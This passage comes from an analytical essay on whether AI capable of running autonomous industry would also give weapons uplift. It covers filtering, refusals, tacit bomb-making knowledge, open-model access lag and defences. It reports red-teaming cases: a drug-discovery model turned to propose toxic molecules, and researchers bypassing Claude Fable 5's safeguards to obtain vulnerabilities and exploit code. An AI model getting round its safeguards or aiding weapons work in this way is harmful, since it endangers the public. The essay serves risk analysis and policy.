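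Chemistry is harder to remove because the industry would use it everywhere, to refine ore, etch chips and make plastics. The industry could do without toxicology once no people were left in the factories. Until then, an AI working alongside people has to know which substances would hurt them, and somebody could misuse that knowledge. Chan and colleagues describe how researchers took only hours to make a drug-discovery model propose toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. The overlap is more worrying for terrorism than for the Great Filter, because a poison doesn't reproduce and would have to reach nearly everyone to end a civilization.

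Nuclear engineering falls between the two. An industry could in principle get its power from coal or sunlight, and Roland and colleagues' experiment suggests that developers can remove much of a small model's knowledge of nuclear physics without harming the rest. But an AI that took over today's power grid would need to know how to run its reactors, or at least shut them down safely.

But removing nuclear physics from an industrial AI's knowledge would leave most of what it could contribute to a large arsenal, which is the capacity to process materials and manufacture precise parts in quantity. Any filter that removed that capacity would also remove the ability to run an industry. A state with its own nuclear scientists could supply the missing physics and use the AI for everything else. Separation therefore looks much more promising for biological weapons than for nuclear arsenals.

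### Inability and refusal

Most companies currently safeguard their models by training them to refuse dangerous requests and using separate classifiers to screen inputs and outputs. Anthropic points out that these measures leave the underlying knowledge in place. An industrial AI that could help with a weapon but refused would therefore not be a counterexample to the bundling claim, which is about ability. The refusals might still prevent a war for as long as they lasted, so they could matter a great deal to the Great Filter.

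Developers can combine data filtering with refusal training. Rathi and Radford found that a model doesn't have to understand a dangerous subject to recognise questions it should refuse. They trained models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. Models trained on data filtered with their best method refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. Rathi and Radford think these models had learned to tell familiar material from unfamiliar, which is easier than judging whether a request is harmful. Models trained on data with whole medical documents removed did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

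It is hard to tell from an AI's answers whether it is unable or unwilling to help with weapons. A wrong answer could come from ignorance, suppressed knowledge, or training to give unhelpful answers. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that a model probably lacks an ability if varied and determined efforts fail to bring it out. To claim that an industrial AI was incapable of helping with weapons, its developers would need such evidence, and would need to collect it again whenever the AI learned something new.

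### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would compare two AIs trained identically, except that one never saw text relevant to weapons. Each would run a sealed industrial site, or a very detailed simulation of one, for a long time without human help. The researchers would introduce faults that neither AI had seen, including some like the contaminated water, where the cause and the damage are in different parts of the system. They would then measure how much each AI helped novices and experts with harmless stand-ins for weapons work. Finally, they would give the filtered AI a laboratory, ask it to master a harmless subject also withheld from its training, and record how long it took to catch up with the other AI.

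Neither AI could run the site today, but researchers could start with a single workshop. Roland and colleagues' modules would let them compare many versions of one model without training each separately. They could delete the virology and nuclear modules and then test the model on broken pumps and bad batches of chips, which would already be more informative than another reading comprehension test.

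If the filtered AI could keep a full industry running, gave no substantial weapon uplift and took decades to learn what had been filtered out, then it would be false that every feasible AI capable of autonomous industry also provides such uplift, at least for the weapons tested. If it ran the industry but learned the missing material within weeks, filtering would delay uplift only briefly. If it couldn't run the industry at all, the claim would become more plausible, but a better filter might still work.

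## From a design to a working weapon

Someone who got a complete weapon design from an AI would still need materials, a plant to process them, and the practical skill to make parts that work. Autonomous industry consists largely of those three things, so it might supply what that person lacks.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Skill is the least obvious of the three. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that bomb making depends on tacit knowledge, which they defined as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). Riding a bicycle is an example, since few people who can do it could explain how. Documents and computer files therefore can't fully pass on such knowledge.

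If the argument is right, people could partly uninvent nuclear weapons. The physics textbooks would survive disarmament, but once the last designers had died without training successors, anyone who wanted a bomb would have to repeat much of the original learning. MacKenzie and Spinardi thought even a ban on nuclear tests might erase some of this knowledge.

The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* summarizes the evidence. At the start of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, physicists expected the hard part to be producing the nuclear material. One of them advised a colleague not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet designers took four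 years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also took longer, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

These delays are weaker evidence than they look. As MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, the Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry in a country wrecked by war. Nobody can say how much of the four years it spent building that industry and how much it spent learning the designers' skills.

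*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis 2013), an article in the CIA's journal, describes two cases that come closer to isolating skill. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. Its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written, yet their first two tests failed, one so badly that the tower holding the device was left standing. But Livermore was trying new designs, which can fail for experienced people too. In the second case, China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and some of the nuclear material in 1982, according to news reports. Dennis thinks this hardly sped Pakistan up. If the reports are true, that would be good evidence that tacit knowledge matters, but we don't know how long Pakistan would have taken without the gift.

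Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but does not stop it. MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly.

Later work also treats skill as only part of what a country would have to lose. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) argues that lasting disarmament means taking apart a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and ideas about what the weapons are for. The nuclear powers are working to maintain that system. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) devotes much of a recent magazine to how it preserves its weapons knowledge and teaches it to new staff.

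### Three physicists, a sect and a lost material

In the spring of 1964, Livermore asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn eventually left for other work. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because officials wondered which countries would be next to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), which published newly declassified documents about the project, describes how the laboratory kept the physicists apart from its weapons designers. They could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that nobody could give away a secret through a facial expression.

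After about three years, they had a design apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to build. James Frank, a veteran designer at Livermore, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb.

If Frank was right, keeping designs secret was already a weak barrier in 1967, which limits how much an AI could help a state. A government that can afford the rest of a nuclear programme can usually find a few good physicists, so an AI that did their work would raise its chance of a basic weapon only slightly. A small group without such people would gain more. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have produced the design, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates.

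The experiment provides much less evidence about building a weapon. The rules excluded engineering and fabrication, nobody built the device, and government reviewers have removed most of the technical content from the public documents. According to one surviving appendix, the major expense would have been producing the plutonium, at an estimated $60 million for the plant, in 1960s money, and $10 million a year to run it, including salaries for several hundred people. The physicists also saw no way to design a credible thermonuclear weapon, the far more powerful kind, without testing it. Thermonuclear weapons make up today's largest arsenals, so the experiment provides the least evidence about the nuclear weapons most able to end a civilization.

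Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect with money, laboratories and scientifically trained members, tried to build and use biological and chemical weapons. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread disease, but none of these attempts is known to have killed anyone. In 1995 its members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people.

The failures show that money and trained scientists don't guarantee a biological weapon, but they don't show that the sect failed for lack of tacit knowledge. Researchers who later examined samples from one release found a vaccine strain, which is practically harmless to people. That looks more like a failure of materials or information than of tacit knowledge, and advice might help with some failures of that sort. This is also only one case, and the sect's success with gas suggests that the result depended partly on the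 type of weapon.

Some of the practical skill needed in biology is also becoming less scarce. Dennis cites PCR, a routine method for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Nature's *The trouble with replication* reported in 2014 that British researchers thought biology was undergoing the reverse of uninvention.

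Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. The United States produced it in the 1980s and later needed more to refurbish the warheads on its Trident missiles. By then, nobody knew how to make it. A government audit found that the responsible agency had kept few records and that almost all the staff with the expertise had retired or left, according to Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed; government labs forgot how to make parts*. This delayed the refurbishment by at least a year and added $69 million to its cost, according to *How the US Forgot How to Make Trident Missiles* (2009), a Sunday Herald report.

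The United States had the design, the money and decades of experience, and it still lost the ability to make one component. This is good evidence that such knowledge can disappear, though the laboratories did recover it. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the government had only needed to give the job some emphasis. The group favours disarmament and was responding to people who had used the loss to argue for building new warheads, so both sides had reasons to slant their accounts. The United States also needed a material that would work in an existing warhead, while a country designing its first bomb could choose a design that doesn't use it.

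Nuclear Watch New Mexico points out that Los Alamos's own account attributed the trouble to an impurity. The original makers hadn't realized that their process depended on it, so they could not have written it down or taught it to an apprentice. Someone had to investigate why the new batches were different. An AI running a chip factory would need to do the same kind of investigation whenever a batch went wrong.

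### If AI can learn the chip makers' skills

Lee thinks tacit knowledge could also keep AI from running industry. In his debate with Cotra, he imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He says the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings prevent a particular problem on a particular machine.

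If AI can't acquire unwritten skills, it may be unable to make either weapons or chips, and without chips it can't run an autonomous industry. But if it can learn the unwritten skills that chip making requires, we have less reason to expect such skills to keep it from making weapons. Anyone who expects autonomous industry soon therefore has little reason to be reassured by how hard it was to copy the bomb.

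The extent of the symmetry depends on how AI would acquire the skills. In her debate with Lee, Cotra suggests that companies might train AI directly on the tasks, because automating the Taiwanese workers' jobs would be profitable. Or AI might become good enough at learning to pick up unfamiliar jobs from textbooks and by trial and error. She expects AI to be much better in both respects within ten years.

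Training on industrial tasks wouldn't directly carry over to weapons. A chip factory repeats the same operations and measures the results, so its owner can collect a great deal of training data. Weapon designers produce much less data, and governments keep it secret. Dennis says that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 designers with full experience, and that training an excellent astrophysicist to join them took roughly ten years. Training an AI to operate etching machines wouldn't teach it anything about those designers' work. A nuclear power could train an AI on its own design records, but it already has the weapons.

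The AI might still have related skills. Nobody on the Manhattan Project had built an atomic bomb before, but they had plenty of experience in metallurgy, chemistry and experimental physics. Dennis adds that many American physicists then had built radios as a hobby, which taught them to solder and to find faults in electronics. India and Israel seem to have used knowledge from their civilian nuclear programmes. An AI trained to run every part of an industry would have more of these skills than any person, although fewer of them in biology.

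The ability to learn by trial and error could carry over much further, because it isn't tied to one subject. But even a very quick learner has to run trials and wait for the results. As a made-up example, suppose a person needs 100 attempts to master a process and an AI needs 10. If each attempt takes a week, the AI finishes in ten weeks and the person in almost two years. If each attempt uses a year's supply of a scarce material, the AI needs ten years.

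Nuclear weapon designers get few chances to practise and rely heavily on computer simulations. Dennis reports that 10% to 30% of American nuclear tests were to check the simulations rather than a particular weapon. Designers were often happy if a result came within 25% of the prediction, and they told MacKenzie and Spinardi emphatically that the simulations had not removed the need for human judgement. An AI without the test data could write its own simulation but would have trouble checking it. In biology, much of the skill is general laboratory skill, which an AI with a laboratory could practise in ordinary research.

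The symmetry is therefore only partial. An AI that learned chip making from vast amounts of factory data might be no better at building weapons than a good engineer from a neighbouring field. An AI that could restart Lee's abandoned factories from the textbooks would be far more worrying, though it would still need somewhere to practise.

If an AI did learn a weapon maker's skills, the uninvention MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped for would be much harder to achieve. People's skills die with them, but an AI's skills are stored in its parameters, which people could copy exactly even if they couldn't explain the skills. A copy might have to adjust to different machines, but it wouldn't need a ten-year apprenticeship.

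### Turning factories to arms

The owner of an autonomous industry would have the machines to practise on and the capacity to produce weapons in quantity. Binder claims that an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. The method behind this claim uses Leontief's input-output tables. In 1945, Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

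The war planners who took up Leontief's method were limited by the number of workers, since people who make shells can't also make machine tools or serve in the army. Binder argues that full automation removes that limit. An owner would need no workers to build the arsenal and fewer and fewer soldiers to use it, so a country with a small population could have more firepower than a much larger one.

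A country with autonomous industry would still have to choose between weapons and growth. In Binder's model, an economy that reinvests all its output doubles roughly every year, and one that reinvests half doubles every 20 months. Binder has the other half going to consumer goods, but it could as easily go to weapons. After five years, a country that spent half its output on weapons from the start would have an economy 8 times its original size, while one that reinvested everything would have grown to 32 times. If the

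second country then switched half its output to weapons, it would make four times as many per year as the first, but it would have been unarmed until then.

These figures are for an economy that is already automated. Binder expects that, starting from today's economy, electricity generation would take about four years to double and robot production would take a few years to reach tens of millions, so whoever first has an AI able to run industry will not immediately have a giant arsenal.

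Input-output tables also can't show whether a country's engineers, human or artificial, could make a nuclear weapon work, though they can show whether it has enough steel and machining for a million drones. Binder's argument is strong for converting car factories to drone production, which is mainly a matter of quantity. But a nuclear arsenal would require specialized plants that most countries don't have. An autonomous industry could build them, but it would be building new plants rather than converting existing ones.

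Someone who can only ask the AI questions is in a very different position from the owner.

| What a weapon requires | The owner of an autonomous industry | A user who gets only advice |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Can get one if the AI has the knowledge | Can get one if the AI has the knowledge and doesn't refuse |
| Practical skill | Can have the AI practise with its own machines | Has to learn by hand or recruit people who already know how |
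| Materials | May be able to mine and refine them | Has to buy or steal them |
| Plant | Can build it | Has to find, rent or build it |

A customer who can order parts from automated factories falls somewhere between the two. The factories would supply the practical skill and equipment, but their owner could refuse suspicious orders. The protection this gives depends on whether anyone can tell what a part is for, which is easier for a finished component than for a piece of metal with many ordinary uses.

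### Whether controlled materials remain a barrier

If an AI gives users only advice, controls on materials are probably the strongest remaining protection against their building a nuclear weapon. The National Security Archive calls access to fissile material, the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb, the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Long after the Nth Country Experiment, Selden said that a terrorist group could build a bomb "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources". An AI's advice could provide much of the technical knowledge, but not the fissile material or other resources.

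Many controls on weapons programmes work by stopping a sale, so controls are much weaker against the owner of an industry that makes all its own parts and obtains its own materials. The owner would still need suitable ore and time to build the plants, and many countries have signed treaties that forbid them to make nuclear weapons. But other governments would have to enforce those treaties without being able to cut off supplies.

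They would have to find the plants, then either persuade the owner to stop or destroy the plants. Governments have done this before. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that American intelligence followed even South Africa's small, secret programme in reasonable detail. Dennis mentions Israel's raid on an Iraqi reactor and the Stuxnet computer worm, which targeted controllers in Iran's enrichment programme. But he also says that intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's later efforts, apparently because they expected Iraq to start with newer methods than the wartime one it used.

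Autonomous industry might make such plants harder to find. Livermore's imagined plutonium plant employed several hundred people, any of whom might have talked to a foreign government. A plant run by machines would have no employees, and it might attract less attention in a country where new factories were opening every week. But the plants would still be large and use a lot of power, and inspectors might have AI to help them look.

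The difficulty of getting materials offers less protection against biological weapons, which don't require mines or reactors. The main obstacle for users is turning advice into successful laboratory work, which the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial rarely managed. Owning an industry built on metal and silicon might not help much with this. Its owner could build a virology laboratory, but so could any other rich organization.

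## How many actors would gain

The last premise in the argument for the bundling claim is that many actors can direct the AI. Only those who can direct it toward a weapon get any uplift. An organization with its own virology laboratory, for example, would gain nothing from an industrial AI that it couldn't use or that refused to help it. The same model could therefore help one company or millions of people, depending on who can use it and what its owner lets them do.

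The number of actors can matter more than how much each one gains. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every actor trying to get a civilization-ending weapon has a chance *q* of 1 in 10,000 of obtaining and using one in a given year. If N actors try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>

With ten actors, the yearly risk is about 0.1%. An AI that quadrupled each actor's chance would raise the risk to 0.4%. If the AI instead increased the number of actors to 1,000 without changing each actor's chance, the risk would be 9.5%, and with 10,000 actors it would be 63%. Hardly anyone wants to end civilization, so the number of actors should be far smaller than the number of people with access to the AI. But it also includes governments that would use such a weapon only to win a war.

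### How long an ability stays with a few developers

Access lag is the time between the first AI with a given ability and its availability to many actors. Researchers usually estimate it from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A developer that has published a model's parameters can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Users can often undo its training to refuse dangerous requests, too, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.)

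In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day, they took the open model with the highest score on Epoch AI's capabilities index and found the last date when it would have matched the leading model. To allow for noise, they recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results and counted the open model as matching if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they required its actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

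The true lag may be longer still. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Closed companies also keep some of their best models to themselves. Epoch AI can't score those, even though the access lag starts as soon as the first such model exists.

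AISI, which measured only hacking ability, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months before it. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. AISI warns that its results don't support conclusions about other abilities, or about whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the open-weight model Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

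The price of a given ability also falls quickly. AISI compared two models on tasks that both solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28 at the developer's advertised price.

Training gets cheaper for two reasons, which Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine in one formula. If a developer spends *i* dollars on computing, the performance of its model is

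p = f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i)).

Here f<sub>h</sub> converts dollars into computing operations, and f<sub>a</sub> converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f<sub>h</sub>, and better algorithms improve f<sub>a</sub>. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while the computing needed for a fixed result in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these rates would halve the cost of that result about every six and a half months, or cut it 160-fold over four years. The actual cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy fell by a similar factor, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Nobody knows whether the same rates would hold for an industrial AI, but if they did, one that cost $1 billion to train would cost $1 million about five and a half years later.

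### Why industry may be different

All these measurements come from work on a computer. The closest thing to a physical task is Epoch AI's test of whether models can reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Open models trail by about seven months on that test, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Nobody has measured the lag for diagnosing a faulty turbine.

Open models may catch up quickly on benchmarks partly because much of what a developer needs, such as internet text, is public, and because a developer can also train its model on a rival's answers, a method called distillation. If a company had trained its AI for years on its own factory records and robots, rivals couldn't download that data or easily copy the AI's skills by asking it questions. If AI instead learns industrial work mainly through a general ability to learn, as Cotra thinks it might, private factory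 data would offer much less protection from rivals.

Someone who downloaded an industrial AI would still need mines, robots and power plants, and those don't get cheaper just because the model is free. But they could ask it for advice about a weapon straight away. The ability to run industry and the ability to help with weapons could therefore spread at very different speeds, even if the same model has both.

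An industrial AI might also be easier to keep private than a chatbot. Chatbot companies earn money by letting the public use their models, whereas the owner of an automated industry could sell metal and machines without giving customers access to the AI. A spy could still steal the parameters. Pilz and colleagues list rival companies, states and major terrorist groups among the possible thieves, and the access lag ends for a thief on the day of the theft.

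### Restrictions in 2026

A company that runs a model on its own computers can let people use it while limiting which of its capabilities they get. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. It released the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards against help with hacking, to a small group of organizations that defend software and infrastructure. When someone asks Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or seems to be trying to distil it, classifiers pass the request to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also planned to let selected biologists use the model without the biology and chemistry safeguards.

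Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a technique that would defeat the safeguards across a wide range of requests. They found none, although AISI made some progress toward one in a short test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such techniques out, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people using them.

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export controls of this kind in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude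 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the order withheld very little capability from anyone. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had a lot to lose in the dispute, but others could check the claim because it tested several rivals' models.

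Anthropic trained a new classifier and promised the government earlier access to future models. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that the department reserved the right to bring them back if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Tristan Bove called the result a "fragile truce" in Fortune (*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

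According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. When Anthropic's own models returned, the company kept the two levels of access. It restored Fable 5 for everyone, but at first restored Mythos 5 only for a set of American organizations.

These restrictions work only because the companies hold the parameters. A government can have a hosted model withdrawn worldwide in an evening, but it cannot withdraw files that people have already downloaded. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with exploits and attacks in tests by AISI and its American counterpart. If open models do catch up within months, restricting closed models delays access to these capabilities only by months.

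### Staying ahead or preparing

Pilz and colleagues call the falling cost of a fixed level of performance the access effect. The same progress also has a performance effect, which is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. The biggest spenders therefore discover new abilities first and can stay ahead while earlier ones spread to others. They have also increased their spending faster than everyone else, which widens their lead. Dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the biggest developers' models, which is a reason to watch those developers closely. Specialized biology models are an exception because they can be both dangerous and cheap. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, a language model of the same period.

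The lead is less reassuring if the danger comes from a fixed level of ability, as Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). If a model is good enough to help a novice make a dangerous virus, it makes no difference to the victims that another company has a better one. Toner was answering a proposal to keep such models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding parameters and building in safeguards. She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. Keeping a fixed AI ability from spreading would likewise require increasingly intrusive controls, which would become less effective over time.

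Toner proposes instead treating the access lag as an "adaptation buffer". Once a leading model shows a dangerous ability, everyone knows roughly what criminals will be able to do later, and society can use the interval to prepare. She would lengthen the interval by modestly delaying the release of open models and by forecasting dangerous abilities before they appear. In 2025 she thought the interval had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, also want society to adapt, because controlling the spread of AI gets harder as developers multiply and blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones.

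Like Toner, Pilz and colleagues would use the interval to prepare. They differ more over how much better AI helps the defender. Pilz and colleagues hope that leading developers can use their superior models to protect everyone against weaker ones, but concede that this may fail in biology. Toner agrees that this approach sometimes works but puts more weight on measures that may need no AI, such as stockpiles and emergency plans.

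Toner's plan depends on finishing the preparations within the interval. A software company can send out a fix in days. Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to defenders in April, two months before it released Fable 5 to the public. A country can't build up its medical stockpiles and disease monitoring that quickly. Toner says that if AI advances very fast, with several new dangers arriving within a few years, she doesn't like our chances.

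### Whether defence could cancel the uplift

The uplift p₁ − p₀ describes only an actor's chance of getting a working weapon. The chance of disaster also depends on how many actors try and on whether the weapon does what they want. If N actors each have a small chance *p* of getting the weapon, and a weapon has a chance *h* of ending civilization despite the defences, the expected number of disasters is N × p × h. AI leaves the world no less safe than before if

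N₁ × p₁ × h₁ ≤ N₀ × p₀ × h₀.

Suppose AI quadruples each actor's chance of getting a weapon and multiplies the number of capable actors by ten. Defence would then have to cut *h* to a fortieth of its old value, or stop most attempts before anyone gets a weapon.

In biology, some defences do stop attempts early. Toner suggests more screening of access to key materials and services, such as companies that make DNA to order. *To defend against malicious AI, the United States needs to build a robust digital immune system* (2025), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, proposes training AI to recognize malicious DNA designs, among other threats. These defences reduce *p*, and they help most against people who have to buy what they need, since the owner of a well-equipped laboratory could avoid some of the checks.

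Detection, medicine and protective equipment come later and reduce *h*. AI could help spot an outbreak sooner by monitoring disease data, but an early warning is only useful if somebody can act on it.

Medicine benefits most directly from scientific ability. Anthropic says that its experts did parts of drug design about ten times as fast with Mythos 5, and that nine of 14 protein targets yielded strong candidates. A candidate still has to go through trials and then be manufactured. Pilz and colleagues doubt that a better model guarantees a cure, because even a very good protein predictor might not find an antidote to something a somewhat weaker model designed. In one of Anthropic's tests, its models beat specialized systems at predicting how changes to a virus used in gene therapy would affect its outer shell, but the company warned that the same ability could also help someone design dangerous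 viruses.

Restricting access also slows the defenders. Fable 5 passes most biology and chemistry questions to a weaker model, so a medical researcher without special permission can't use its full ability. Anthropic plans to reduce this problem by giving selected biologists more access, but it has to choose them well.

A good mask can block a germ that nobody has identified, so people can make protective equipment years before an attack. Automated factories could produce masks and air filters in enormous numbers. If these kept the people who run power plants and food supplies healthy, industrial society might survive a disease that killed a great many others. This is probably the best case for AI-run industry strengthening defence more than attack, but the equipment has to exist before the disease appears.

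Defenders can do far less once an attacker has explosive weapons. No medicine or mask protects a city from a nuclear blast, and Pilz and colleagues cite a review suggesting that missiles favour the attacker. Automated factories could build interceptors, but an enemy with similar factories could build more missiles. Defence against a nuclear arsenal therefore has to reduce *p*, mostly by finding the materials and plants before anyone has a bomb. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that controls on nuclear weapons have been at least partly enforceable because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck. Those controls still required a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. The main protection against a state that already has an arsenal is still the threat of retaliation.

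### One developer, several states or anyone with a computer

If one developer kept the industrial AI to itself, the premise that many actors can direct it would be false, so the bundling claim could be true without putting weapons within wide reach. The developer and its government would still have the uplift, and everyone else's safety would depend on their intentions and how well they guarded the parameters. Pilz and colleagues' model suggests that the developer couldn't keep the capability to itself for more than a few years unless it used its lead to stop others from catching up.

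Several states could acquire AI capable of autonomous industry by training their own models or stealing one. The number of actors would be small, but each would have scientists, money and land for factories, the combination that matters most for a nuclear arsenal. Two hostile states are enough for a war. However, the threat of retaliation against their cities can restrain states in a way that it can't restrain an anonymous group.

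An open-weight release would let anyone who could afford the necessary computers run the model. At first, people might rent expensive machines to do this, but Toner notes that a task needing a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. Most of these people would still be unable to build a nuclear arsenal, so the danger would be greatest for biological weapons. That danger would depend on whether the AI could make up for users' lack of laboratory skill and whether its developer had filtered out the relevant biology. Every developer of a sufficiently capable open model would have to do that filtering, because a single unfiltered release would be enough to create the risk and nobody could take it back.

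## Whether the order becomes a short race

Once many actors can get an AI's help with a civilization-ending weapon, the Great Filter depends on how long they have that help before machines can survive without people. There are two accounts of how this order comes about.

On one view, the weapons always come first, because a weapon has to work only once, while an autonomous industry has to keep making every part of itself. Any civilization would therefore learn to destroy itself long before its machines could outlive it, whatever its laws and companies were like. On the other view, the two are in a race. Most people need AI's help to get the weapons, and self-sufficient machines need AI too, so both arrive within a few decades of each other. The order then depends on how fast companies build robots and how well developers guard their models.

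If you count weapons held by governments, Earth's history fits the fixed sequence. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) describes the first atomic test as the first man-made risk to humanity's whole future, because some people at the time worried that it would ignite the atmosphere. He thinks the American and Soviet arsenals that followed were a much greater risk. Weapons that might have ended civilization therefore existed decades ago, and nobody has yet built machines that could outlive us.

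But nuclear arsenals held by a few governments have not been a filter for us so far. Bostrom's later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), counts nine states with nuclear weapons and no other group believed ever to have had one. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though there were 70,000 warheads at the peak of the Cold War. The race in the AI era is therefore about weapons held by many actors.

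### Bostrom's urn

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. We can't uninvent a technology once we have drawn it. He thinks we have avoided a black ball so far through luck rather than careful policy.

He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered a way to make a nuclear bomb from common household materials. Keeping it secret would have failed, because other people would have had the same idea, and persuading them not to publish would have meant telling them why. Governments could have tried to confiscate the materials, but only after some cities had been destroyed, and they would have needed extremely intrusive policing to succeed. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard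 to make, but this difficulty did not result from how people chose to do physics.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, a civilization will at some point gain abilities that make its devastation extremely likely unless it changes how it governs itself. He calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition". In it, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve problems that need every country's cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't argue that it is true.

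If the bundling claim is true and access is wide, AI-run industry could be a black ball that looks like a beneficial technology. A civilization would develop the AI to make cheap metal and machines, and would get help with weapons as well. But a vulnerable world wouldn't necessarily stay silent. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. A civilization could recover from either and spread to other stars a few centuries later. It could also change its institutions in time to avoid devastation, and Bostrom says his hypothesis doesn't mean we are doomed.

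Bostrom also says that a vulnerability opens when somebody discovers an easy way to cause destruction, and closes when protection becomes affordable or the technology is lost. Self-sufficient machines would end the Great Filter's race differently, without making people any harder to kill. If people were killed, the machines would survive and could become visible, which is the problem raised in the visibility objection.

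### Choosing which technology comes first

If a civilization can choose the order in which it develops technologies, it may be able to avoid some of the danger. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) compares superintelligence with advanced nanotechnology, which Bostrom feared people would use in war or terrorism. If superintelligence came first, it could help us avoid the dangers of nanotechnology, but if nanotechnology came first, we would have to survive it and then face superintelligence as well.

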